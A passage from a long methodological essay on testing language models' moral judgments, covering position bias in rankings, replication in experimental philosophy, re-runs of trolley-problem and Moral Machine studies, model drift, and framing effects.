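Some of the rankings that passed had little to do with morality. When Grok compared the most severe wrongs in the original order, it ranked a man stopping his wife from leaving home or seeing anyone as the worst of the seven, and an ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. When the two situations in each pair were swapped, it ranked the joke worst and the treatment of the wife least bad. The situation it judged worse changed in 20 of the 21 pairs because Grok chose the same number both times, so its rankings depended almost entirely on position. Yet both sets of comparisons passed the loosest test, and the second also passed the mixture test.

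A transitive ranking is therefore evidence only of a stable ordering under one presentation. Sorting the acts by the length of their descriptions would also produce a transitive ranking. The researchers treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence. GPT-5.2's results are more encouraging, since it gave exactly the same ranking in both orders in two of the six blocks.

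When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all blocks and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this an artefact, because the average can fit a ranking that none of the separate sets supports. That objection is fair for averaging over severity, since a model may have good reason to rank mild and serious wrongs differently. But averaging over the two orders cancels a preference for one position and may reveal a ranking that this preference had hidden. Averaging the orders but keeping the blocks separate would be a better test.

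A model may also produce cycles by mixing several coherent rankings. If it follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (worst first) a third of the time each, it will judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think something like this happens. They asked seven open-weight models which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Even after they controlled for prompt wording and order, all seven models gave answers too inconsistent for a single noisy ranking to explain.

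A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain several value systems, absorbed from many authors. But they also found nearly five rankings when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of US cities, which have only one correct order. Several rankings can evidently come from patchy knowledge or inconsistent guessing, so finding them in moral choices does not show that a model holds several moral views.

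Transitivity may not be necessary for good moral judgment. According to the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive, and that we must therefore give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. Different considerations might matter in different comparisons, such as privacy when comparing the diary with cheating, and trust when comparing it with the promise. People's rankings can also change with the question. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies with 719 participants that which of two acts people judge morally better can depend on how the researcher asks. A cycle might therefore reflect a considered view if it survives every change of order and wording, but not if it disappears when the options swap places.

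To test a ranking for competence, a researcher has to change the wrongs being ranked. They could take the seven acts from one block and make one of them milder, so that the man asks his wife to stay at home one evening instead of locking her in. A competent model should move that act down the ranking and leave the other six in the same order, whichever situation comes first.

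## What replication found in experimental philosophy

Many tests of language models start from an effect reported in people. If that report was a fluke, a model that doesn't show the effect is no more consistent than people, and a model that does show it may be repeating its training data. Experimental philosophers have now repeated enough of their own experiments to say which effects these tests can rely on.

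### Forty studies, repeated

Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, organised 20 teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. For each year they selected the most cited paper and two others at random. They replaced some papers whose studies would have been too demanding to repeat, so simple questionnaires are slightly overrepresented in the sample. They also included papers that reported no effect if the original researchers had based a substantial claim on that result.

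Researchers disagree about when a replication has succeeded, so the project used several criteria. The teams that ran the replications judged just over three quarters of them successful, and about the same share repeated the original pattern of statistical significance. The strictest criterion required the original effect to be no larger than the upper end of the replication's 95% confidence interval, and 24 of 34 studies (71%) met it. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, obtained 39%, 36% and 47% respectively on similar measures.

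The criteria can give different verdicts on the same result. For example, an original study with 20 people per group might find an effect of *d* = 0.8, and a replication with 400 per group might find 0.2. The new result is statistically significant, so the effect seems to exist. But its confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, far below 0.8, so the replication fails by the strictest criterion. A more lenient test requires only that the new effect exceed the lower end of the original's interval, which here is roughly 0.15, so the replication passes. Cova and colleagues report that 28 of the 34 studies (82%) passed that test. The test is generous because a smaller original study has a wider interval, which is easier to fall inside.

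The comparison with psychology is inexact because the psychology project told its teams to repeat the last study in each paper, and Cova's project did not. Cova and colleagues also suggest that questionable practices were harder to hide in experimental philosophy because researchers belonged to a small community and shared survey accounts. More cynically, they suggest that philosophers lacked the statistical skill to manipulate their data.

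Of the 40 studies, 31 varied the content of a case, for example by making a side effect harmful or helpful. A few varied the context in which people judged the same case, and four compared demographic groups. Effects of content replicated much more often than the other two kinds. Three of the four demographic results failed to replicate. In one of those three, the original study reported no difference and the replication found one.

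The high overall replication rate therefore does little to support the restrictionist challenge, which drew much of its evidence from the effects of context and demographics. Still, a failed replication can be wrong. The project did not reproduce a well-known cultural difference in intuitions about reference that other researchers have reproduced several times. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) attribute another of the project's failures, on intuitions about reference and love, to a sample too small to detect the effect.

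### Culture and gender

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from different cultures disagreed about Gettier cases, in which someone has good reason to believe something true but is right only by luck. For years, philosophers cited this as evidence that intuitions about knowledge depend on culture. Several later teams looked for the difference and did not find it. But later evidence suggests that Americans and Indians do differ, as the same paper reported, on whether a zoo visitor looking at a zebra knows that it isn't a cleverly painted mule.

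Tests also found little support for claims that men and women have different intuitions. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reports that Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested 14 cases on which researchers had suspected that men and women would disagree, and found a difference in only one, about a brain in a vat. Knobe considers that difference real because a separate study of 720 people also found it.

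The cultural difference about reference also survived, but it shrank. In the Gödel case, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the credit. Participants are asked whether John is talking about Schmidt or Gödel when he says "Gödel". In the first studies, Western participants were divided, while a strong majority of Asian participants chose Schmidt. When Knobe looked at all the studies together, both groups were close to evenly split and leaned slightly in opposite directions. Across every story that researchers have used to test such views, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers fitted the theory that most philosophers favour, on which John means Gödel. The difference is real, but people disagree far more within each group than between the groups.

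### Priming and the Truetemp case

In the 2000s, psychologists reported that moral judgments shifted with a person's surroundings even when the question's wording stayed the same. Sitting at a dirty desk supposedly made people harsher, and thinking about cleanliness supposedly made them more lenient. These were priming effects, in which exposure to one thing changes a person's response to another without the person noticing the connection.

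Findings that cleanliness and disgust affect moral judgments replicated poorly. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues ran two experiments on cleanliness with about 40 people each, and found effects of *d* = 0.60 and 0.85. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both in 2014 with the original materials and larger samples of 208 and 126 people, and found effects of about 0.01, which is practically zero. The evidence on disgust was only slightly stronger. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the disgust experiments in 2015, the average effect was 0.11, and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

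Researchers once took priming and framing as evidence that many barely noticeable influences sway people's judgments, according to Knobe (2025) in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Priming effects then repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing effects still look solid. Knobe concludes that framing needs a different explanation, and suggests that people have stable intuitions that contradict one another. His title is too sweeping, because the failures were in social psychology. He accepted this when a reader objected that priming is real in simpler tasks, such as detecting a stimulus.

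Order effects on judgments about knowledge have a more complicated history. In a version of Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right, but he is unaware of the change. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were less willing to say the man knows it is 71 degrees in his room if they had first read a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had first read about a lucky guess. Jennifer Wright found a similar pattern in 2010 with yes-or-no questions.

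Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, tried three times to reproduce the 2008 result and never succeeded. FORRT's *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the finding as failed on the strength of that work alone. Other researchers have since repeated both the 2008 experiment and Wright's two, with much larger samples:

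| Experiment | After clear knowledge | Truetemp alone | After a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, 2008 (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Repeat with 1,626 people | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first, 2010 (share saying "yes") | 40% | – | 55% |
| Repeat with 740 people | 41% | 39% | 57% |
| Wright's second, 2010 (share saying "yes") | 57% | – | 84% |
| Repeat with 555 people | 65% | 61% | 68% |

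The pattern did not reappear on the rating scale or in the last experiment, which used Lehrer's own story about a surgeon who implants a device. But in the replication of Wright's first experiment, the lucky guess raised the share of "yes" answers from 39% to 57%. The replicators lean towards calling this a false positive. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, though, and Wright had reported a similar one, so the effect may exist for that story when people answer yes or no.

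Even then, it would be a poor effect to build on. The same experiment contradicted Wright's result on another comparison. After first reading about a woman looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes, 52% of people credited the man with knowledge, compared with 26% in Wright's study. Order effects in trolley cases have a much better replication record.

### Effects that held up

The side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, is the tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, as people did with the company chairman. Knobe (2021) cites studies that found it in several cultures and in young children. Stich and Machery list ten studies in which answers to such cases varied with culture, personality and other factors. Both can be true, since an effect can appear in almost every group and still be stronger in some than in others.

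Gain-loss framing effects have also appeared in a wide range of countries. In a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, and gain-loss framing had the largest effect. They tested the shark vignette, a moral version of the disease problem, the actor-observer bias, the decoy effect and mental accounting. In the decoy effect, an extra option that nobody should want makes a similar option look better. In mental accounting, people treat the same cost differently depending on what they set it against.

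Together, the five framings significantly shifted the ratings of both laypeople and philosophers. The shift was larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not significant. In philosophers, only gain-loss framing had a significant effect by itself. That effect (*p* = 0.006) remains significant even after a strict correction for running five tests (5 × 0.006 = 0.03).

Horvath and Wiegmann found the actor-observer bias in neither group. They think it probably does not exist in these cases, and they cite another failed replication. Their result casts serious doubt on the differences that Tobia and colleagues found, in small samples, between verdicts on the "you" and "Jim" versions. A model that gives both versions the same verdict may therefore be no more consistent than people are.

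Horvath and Wiegmann credit philosophers with an advantage in the shark vignette, because its wording significantly affected only laypeople. That inference is risky because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two barely differ. The researchers would need to test the difference between the groups directly. They concede that nobody could have predicted without experiments where philosophers would do better. Philosophers who want to rely on their training would therefore have to show that it protects them from each kind of influence separately.

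### The dispute over stability

Knobe (2021) argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across both groups and situations, even when individuals disagree. In one large cross-cultural survey, 47% of participants said that someone in a fully determined universe could have free will, and 53% said that such a person could not. The split was much the same in every region of the world, so culture does not explain the disagreement.

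Knobe had already argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are largely stable across demographic groups, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants and calling the results "downright shocking". Stich and Machery replied that he had cherry-picked the literature, and listed 100 studies that do report differences by culture, gender, age, personality or similar factors. Those studies had over 40 million participants in total, or about 93,000 without the three largest. Their reply predates the 2025 post and does not defend priming.

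Stich and Machery concede that several findings from two early papers failed to replicate. But those papers openly attacked the way philosophers work, which Stich and Machery argue made them a target for replication. They knew of no published attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies Knobe relied on.

Stich and Machery also use one of Knobe's examples as evidence against him. A survey of 3,530 people in 19 countries found almost no sign that people become less willing to say that someone knows something when more is at stake. Knobe counted this as evidence of stability. But many philosophers had long insisted that the stakes matter, and Stich and Machery conclude that philosophers are a group with unusual intuitions. They cite two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman in which philosophers' judgments about knowledge differed greatly from those of other academics.

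In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe responds that even the studies on Stich and Machery's list reveal "truly surprising robustness", despite their statistically significant differences. Counting studies cannot settle the disagreement, because Stich and Machery listed only studies that reported a difference and did not include the size of the differences. The same survey of 2,230 people about a Gettier case can support Knobe, because people from different cultures gave similar answers, or Stich and Machery, because answers varied with age, personality and how reflective people were.

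The evidence favours Knobe on the famous early claims about culture and gender, but it favours Stich and Machery on personality and thinking style, where Knobe (2021) agrees that he would not claim stability. He adds that these traits correlate with people's answers only for certain questions. For example, more reflective people are more likely to give the standard answer to Gettier cases and to approve of sacrificing one person in trolley cases.

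### Why findings failed

Studies with small samples often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. If the true effect is *d* = 0.2 and a study has 20 people per group, its chance of a significant result is about 9%. When it does get one, the measured effect must be at least 0.64, more than three times the true size. If journals publish mainly significant results, the literature will contain many exaggerated effects and some that don't exist. A correction for this selection eliminated the average effect of disgust and more than halved that of moral framing.

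Flexible analysis makes false positives more likely. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests five separate subgroups at the 5% level still has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵). In 2012, Weinberg and colleagues returned to the Truetemp case and divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it less showed the same pattern as in the 2008 study, but not significantly, and the team still described this as a trend towards the 2008 finding. Those who enjoy it most showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, but this group had only 28 people. Preregistering comparisons leaves researchers less room to choose them after seeing the data.

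A single vignette may also be unlike others of its kind. The cultural difference in the Gödel case, which looked like a difference in how people think about names, was sometimes smaller, absent or reversed in other stories about names. Knobe suggests people may have been reacting to something peculiar to the Gödel story, such as the stolen credit.

The Truetemp experiments show the same problem. Among people who read the case on its own and answered yes or no, 39% said the man had knowledge in the falling-rock story and 61% said so in the surgeon story. The comparison is rough because the samples were separate, but the 22-point gap is larger than any order effect in the large replications.

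Finally, an effect can be real but too small to matter. In the replication with 1,626 people, reading a clear case of knowledge first lowered the average Truetemp rating from 3.61 to 3.47. The drop just reached significance on a one-sided test, but both averages were on the side of saying the man knows.

An invented example makes the point with verdicts. Suppose that 10,000 people judge an act under each of two wordings, and that 70% approve under one and 68% under the other. The standard error of the difference is

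√(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 10,000) = 0.0065,

or about 0.65 percentage points. The gap is three times as large, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.002. Yet a clear majority approves both times, so a philosopher who wanted to know what most people think would get the same answer from either wording. With 100 people per wording, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the same gap would look like noise.

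Ten small effects of 2 points each, all lowering approval of the act, would reduce it from 70% to 50%. But if each is as likely to raise approval as to lower it, they will mostly cancel out. Their combined effect will typically be about 6 points (2 × √10), and most people will still approve.

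## What happened when model studies were repeated

About a quarter of the experimental philosophy studies that researchers repeated did not hold up, and small samples help explain why some of them failed. Model studies rarely have small samples, because a thousand requests cost little. But when other researchers re-examined two prominent model studies, problems with the prompts weakened the conclusions, even though much of the original data could be reproduced.

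### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

Some psychologists link deliberate reasoning in people to utilitarian judgments. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, looked for a similar link in models. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and sent each model 1,000 requests about Switch and 1,000 about Push. The prompts named the cases without describing them. The Switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

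On Switch, o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. On Push, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. Pfeffer and colleagues called this a "utilitarian turn" and wondered whether logically stronger models are more susceptible to moral arithmetic. They acknowledged that they had not varied their prompts. Prompt wording can matter a great deal. In December 2022, Krügel, Uhl and a colleague asked ChatGPT the same question in different wordings for *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five.

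Himmelreich repeated the study in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He added GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering. With the original Switch prompt, the reasoning models again answered yes far more often than GPT-4o (100% and 87%, against 30%). But GPT-4o-mini answered yes 99% of the time, so a model did not need reasoning to give the utilitarian answer. GPT-4o-mini was already available when Pfeffer and colleagues ran their study, and including it would have cast doubt on their explanation.

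Nine days later, Himmelreich tried other versions of the prompt, with 100 requests for each model and version. The table shows how often each model endorsed pulling the lever:

| Switch prompt (14 March 2026) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case named, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| The same, with "No or Yes" as the options | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
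| Case described, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Case named, "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Case named, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14% rate of yes answers to the request for advice ("Should I…?"), which he thinks triggered its many refusals and evasions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the described version also asked "Should I…?" and GPT-4o answered yes every time. It also answered yes 99% of the time in the "permissible" version, which named the case without describing it. The evasions appeared only when the prompt asked for advice and named the case without describing it.

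The wording of the question affected GPT-4o's verdict as well as how often it gave one. GPT-4o gave 31 clear answers to the original prompt, and 17 of them were "no". When the question was "Should you pull the lever?", it gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and 59 of those answers were "no". The results for this version appear only in the supplement.

A model may answer two versions of a question differently and still be consistent. Himmelreich treats "should" and "permissible" as two ways of eliciting the same disposition, but a person can think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it.

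On Push, part of the original finding survived:

| Push prompt (14 March 2026) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case named, "Should I push…?" | 0% | 7% | 2% (86% refused) | 5% (55% refused) |
| The same, with "No or Yes" as the options | 0% | 0% | 2% (52% refused) | 6% (28% refused) |
| Case described, "Should I push…?" | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% (30% refused) |
| Case named, "Is it morally permissible…?" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

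When the prompt described the case, only the reasoning models endorsed pushing. GPT-4o-mini nonetheless has the highest figure in the table, but that figure is hard to trust because the model also answered "yes" 91% of the time in another version of Switch, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

Comparing two reasoning models with two others cannot show that reasoning caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. The original result may also have been partly due to a peculiarity of o1-mini. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving larger groups, while o1, which also reasons, followed the same pattern as the GPT-4o models.

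Himmelreich suggests that the models have a utilitarian default, which he finds more worrying than a utilitarian turn because a default does not depend on the features of the case. GPT-4o's answers don't fit that description, since it always endorsed pulling the lever and never endorsed pushing the man when both cases were described.

### Nine days apart

GPT-4o's rate on the original Switch prompt fell from 30.3% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March, although Himmelreich used the same prompt, settings and snapshot (a dated version of the model that is supposed to stay fixed) both times. The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. In the first session, the rate was between 30.0% and 30.4% in every quarter of the 1,000 requests. Pfeffer and colleagues had obtained 41.5% from the same snapshot.

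The 95% confidence interval for the first session runs from about 27% to 33%, which excludes both of the other results. It describes the service on one day and is weak evidence about the model in general. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each reply, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration used, but he had not recorded these codes.

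Huang found similar drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where one measure of position bias shifted by 0.09 over seven weeks although the model's name had not changed. According to the study's supplement, the amount of reasoning the model did was the least stable thing about it. Huang also tested the model at maximum reasoning about two weeks after the other settings, so any difference could come from the delay as well as from the reasoning. The program that sends the requests can also affect the results, because some command-line tools add their own material.

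Other models were steadier. When Huang sent thousands of prompts a second time, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6-Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average stance moved by just 0.001. A researcher who counted changed answers instead of comparing the averages on the two dates would have mistaken this noise for a drift in Luna's stance.

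### Who should the car hit?

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned its dilemmas into text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 Chat 7B, and 10,000 to GPT-4. The models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto used their choices to estimate how much features such as age, sex and species changed a character's chance of being spared. He concluded that most models shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but that the models' preferences were often more rigid than people's.

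Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's procedure on Llama 2 and got virtually identical results, a successful replication by the usual standard. They then checked how his program had arranged the options. The larger group was on the Case 1 side in about 75% of the dilemmas about group size. In dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, or swerving against driving on, each alternative was always on the same side.

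With such an arrangement, a model can appear to have moral preferences without reading the dilemmas. Let *w* be the share of dilemmas in which choosing Case 1 saves the larger group, and *p* the probability that the model picks Case 1 whatever the content. The probability that it saves the larger group, minus the probability that it saves the smaller one, is

[*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)] − [*w*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *w*)*p*] = (2*w* − 1)(2*p* − 1).

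A model that always picked Case 1 would seem to favour larger groups by 50 percentage points. Llama 2 picked Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers, which by itself would produce an apparent preference of 3 points on group size and 6 points on passengers. But the program generated almost 25,000 dilemmas about passengers and pedestrians. Even without the invalid fifth of replies, that sample is large enough to put a 6-point artefact more than eight standard errors from zero, so a slight tendency to pick Case 1 could be mistaken for a well-established moral preference.

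When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose "(B)" in nearly all its valid answers. Almost all its apparent preferences reversed, as the formula predicts when *p* falls below one half.

They then balanced the options and tested more models. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several features, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. Two OLMo models showed almost no preferences on most features.

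### How much did trivial changes matter?

Oh and Demberg also gave four open-weight models each dilemma in 16 forms. Some changes were as trivial as putting "###" between the instructions and the cases. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 forms in 12.6% of the dilemmas, and no other model exceeded 1.3%.

These figures may overstate the effect of form, because the models' answers were random draws at a temperature of 0.6 and Oh and Demberg did not report a noise floor. If a model ignored the form and picked its favoured option with probability 0.88 in every dilemma, all 16 of its answers would match only 13% of the time (0.88¹⁶), and any two would differ 21% of the time. On average, 16% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers differed from its original ones with the "Case" labels, and 25% with the letters. Noise could account for much of that, but it is less likely to explain the effect of printing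 the second label first, which changed 37% of answers with "Case" and 52% with letters.

Some of the inconsistency may even be desirable, since a model with no preference between saving men and saving women will look inconsistent when forced to pick one. Oh and Demberg looked separately at dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one feature. They compared a model's answers to the original prompt and to two variants, one with each kind of label, and counted the dilemma as changed unless all three answers matched. Random choices would give a rate of 75%. Llama-3.1-70B's average was 70% when the groups differed in gender, but 22% when they differed in number and 16% when one consisted of pets.

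A positive control used dilemmas in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama-3.1-70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 did so 90% of the time with the "Case" labels but 51% with letters, about what guessing would give. It could not do the task with letters, so its answers in that format don't measure its moral preferences.

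Oh and Demberg conclude that Takemoto's findings do not hold up and that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. Their criticism of the findings is convincing for Llama 2 and for the finer preferences, such as those about fitness. But their conclusion about moral reasoning goes too far, since the largest model they tested with the 16 forms was fairly stable in its preferences about the number of lives and about humans versus pets. They did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with these forms.

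### Old causes and new ones

Experimenters who work with people have long guarded against unbalanced options. Relying on one prompt resembles the old mistake of relying on one vignette. Across Himmelreich's six versions of Switch in which "yes" meant pulling the lever, GPT-4o answered yes 61% of the time on average. The standard error across versions was 18 points, although the figure for each version was accurate to within about 10 points. The standard error is only a rough estimate because he chose the versions deliberately. The choice of dilemma adds further uncertainty. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet alternated between utilitarian and deontological answers across 12 scenarios, so neither Switch nor Push can represent a model's general moral outlook.

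Hidden flexibility is also a problem in studies of models, but it takes a different form. A researcher who tries many analyses on human data and reports the best one is often reporting a chance fluctuation, which a larger study will expose. With models, a researcher who tries many prompts may instead be choosing among real effects. On 14 March 2026, a researcher could have reported that GPT-4o rarely endorses pulling the lever, leans against it or always endorses it, depending on the prompt. Apart from drift, each result would survive an exact repetition. Himmelreich's own study left room for such choices because he did not preregister it, and he collected data on 16 models from four companies but analysed only OpenAI's. He has promised to release all the data.

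Some philosophers already knew the research on trolley cases when they took part in it, which is a human form of contamination. Contamination is harder to avoid with models. A prompt that says "You know the Trolley Problem" cues the model to recall an answer. The case is still familiar when it is described without its name, so GPT-4o's unanimous "yes" to the description could also have come from memory. Familiar text misled the older models that kept their verdicts after small edits had changed a case's morality. The problem also grows with time, because once a prompt has been published, later models may train on it.

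Developers can retire a model or change it without notice, which has no close equivalent in research on people. Nobody can now repeat Pfeffer and colleagues' comparison with o1-mini, because that model has been retired. Oh and Demberg could check the Llama 2 result because anyone can download that model.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Cause of failure | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts after seeing results | Register the prompts, models and exclusions in advance, and publish every prompt tried | Less freedom to repair a faulty prompt |
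| One prompt standing for a question | Use several wordings, balance the options and report the spread | More requests, and a judgment about which wordings ask the same thing |
| Famous vignettes | Write new cases with the same structure and keep them private until the test | New human data for comparison, and no outside checks until release |
| Silent changes | Repeat the test on several dates, mix the conditions within each session and record the system fingerprint | Weeks of waiting, and a code that does not reveal what changed |
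| Retired models | Include a model with downloadable weights and keep all raw replies | Computing hardware, and a model that fewer people may use |
| Trivial effects in huge samples | Decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter | An arguable threshold, and small real effects that go unreported |

Testing extra prompts can take relatively few requests. Himmelreich used 4,400 requests to test eleven versions (seven of Switch and four of Push) on the four models, whereas repeating the two original prompts at full size took 8,000. A hundred requests per version for each model are enough to reveal differences as large as those he found, but not a shift of a few points.

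In Huang's supplement, 139 of 276 estimates of bias differed from zero at the usual 5% level, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Huang then corrected for the number of tests within each configuration and ignored any bias of 0.05 or less. Twenty of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias, so the main finding did not depend on trivial effects.

Preregistration offers weaker protection in model studies than in research on people, because someone can privately run an entire model study for very little money and then register the version that worked. Predictions about new material are more convincing. Huang, for example, recorded the expected biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding any of the model's yes-or-no answers to them.

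A few studies of moral judgment from 2026 have adopted some of these safeguards. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) used 36 prompts, combining four scenarios, three schools of moral thought and three wordings. It ran each prompt only once per model family, for a total of 108 evaluations across three families, so a difference between two wordings could be noise.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had 12 models choose among the two sides of a dilemma, a compromise and a reframed alternative. The main prompt told them to consider ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict. All 12 models chose the compromise or the reframed option less often under a neutral prompt without those criteria. The study therefore warns against treating the preference for such alternatives as a fixed tendency.

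*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports two studies, both registered before data collection, that compared six models' moral ratings across nine language conditions. The first study's registration set a minimum level of agreement between the models that judged the replies. The main study used only direct translations for its ambiguous scenarios, so that freer phrasing in one language could not explain a difference in ratings. Registration lets readers check which comparisons the researchers had planned, but it does not make the scenarios representative.

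## What an inconsistent verdict shows about a model

When a model approves of an act under one wording and rejects it under another, its moral views contradict each other only if both wordings amount to the same question and the answers express moral views at all. Philosophers have long disputed whether the first condition holds for people, and for models the second is also in doubt.

### When the wording carries information

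Two descriptions can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. In an example from their later encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, people allocate more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the matching failure rate. This can be reasonable, because speakers are more likely to mention successes when a team has generally impressed them, and a listener who notices this can learn something about the team. Sher and McKenzie make this argument for descriptions of a single attribute and leave open whether it extends to risky choices such as the disease problem.

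If they are right, people who are good at reading between the lines should show larger framing effects. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern. In its first experiment, 597 people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which treats boys as the standard, and the rest read the reverse. When asked which group is naturally more skilled, people tended to pick the one presented as the standard. Those who did so scored higher on a separate test of reading such hints (80% against 70%). But both versions of the report stated that the two groups performed equally, so people can read a hint correctly and still form a belief the evidence does not support.

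A user who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to "kill the one" may also be revealing an attitude, and a good adviser might respond to it. In an experiment, the wording reveals no attitude because the researcher assigned it, but the model isn't given that information. The researcher could add to both versions that a coin toss decided the wording, and could also ask the model, in separate calls, what the writer of each version probably thinks. If verdicts flip mainly where the model describes the two writers' attitudes differently, the attitude implied by the wording is a plausible cause. It is a poor explanation when the only change is a row of "#" characters. A user's attitude also matters more to how to advise that user than to whether the act is permissible.

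The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020) and defends some framing effects even in people who know that both descriptions fit the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be rational because each description brings out something that is at stake.

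This defence applies to someone who is considering both descriptions. A model that answers each wording in a separate, stateless call sees only one description at a time, so it is more like a person swayed by whichever description they happened to hear. Putting both descriptions in one prompt would test whether the model can identify the conflict between them. But even after recognising the conflict, Agamemnon must still choose, and so must a user who wants to know what to do.

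Researchers can also ask people directly whether a changed detail matters morally. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are relevant. If that holds generally, people's answers would not have the instability they are meant to help diagnose.

### How likely is the frame to decide the verdict?

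Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody is justified in relying on them without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the existence of framing effects is not enough to show unreliability, which depends on how likely it is that a person would have reached a different verdict under the other frame.

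Demaree-Cotton estimates this by subtraction. In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in the other. The lie to the friend was judged worse by 88% of participants who read the stranger version first and by 66% of those who read the friend version first. She concludes that the order decided the verdict for 22% of people. The average across the significant effects she collected was about 20%, well below the 45% probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested would be too high.

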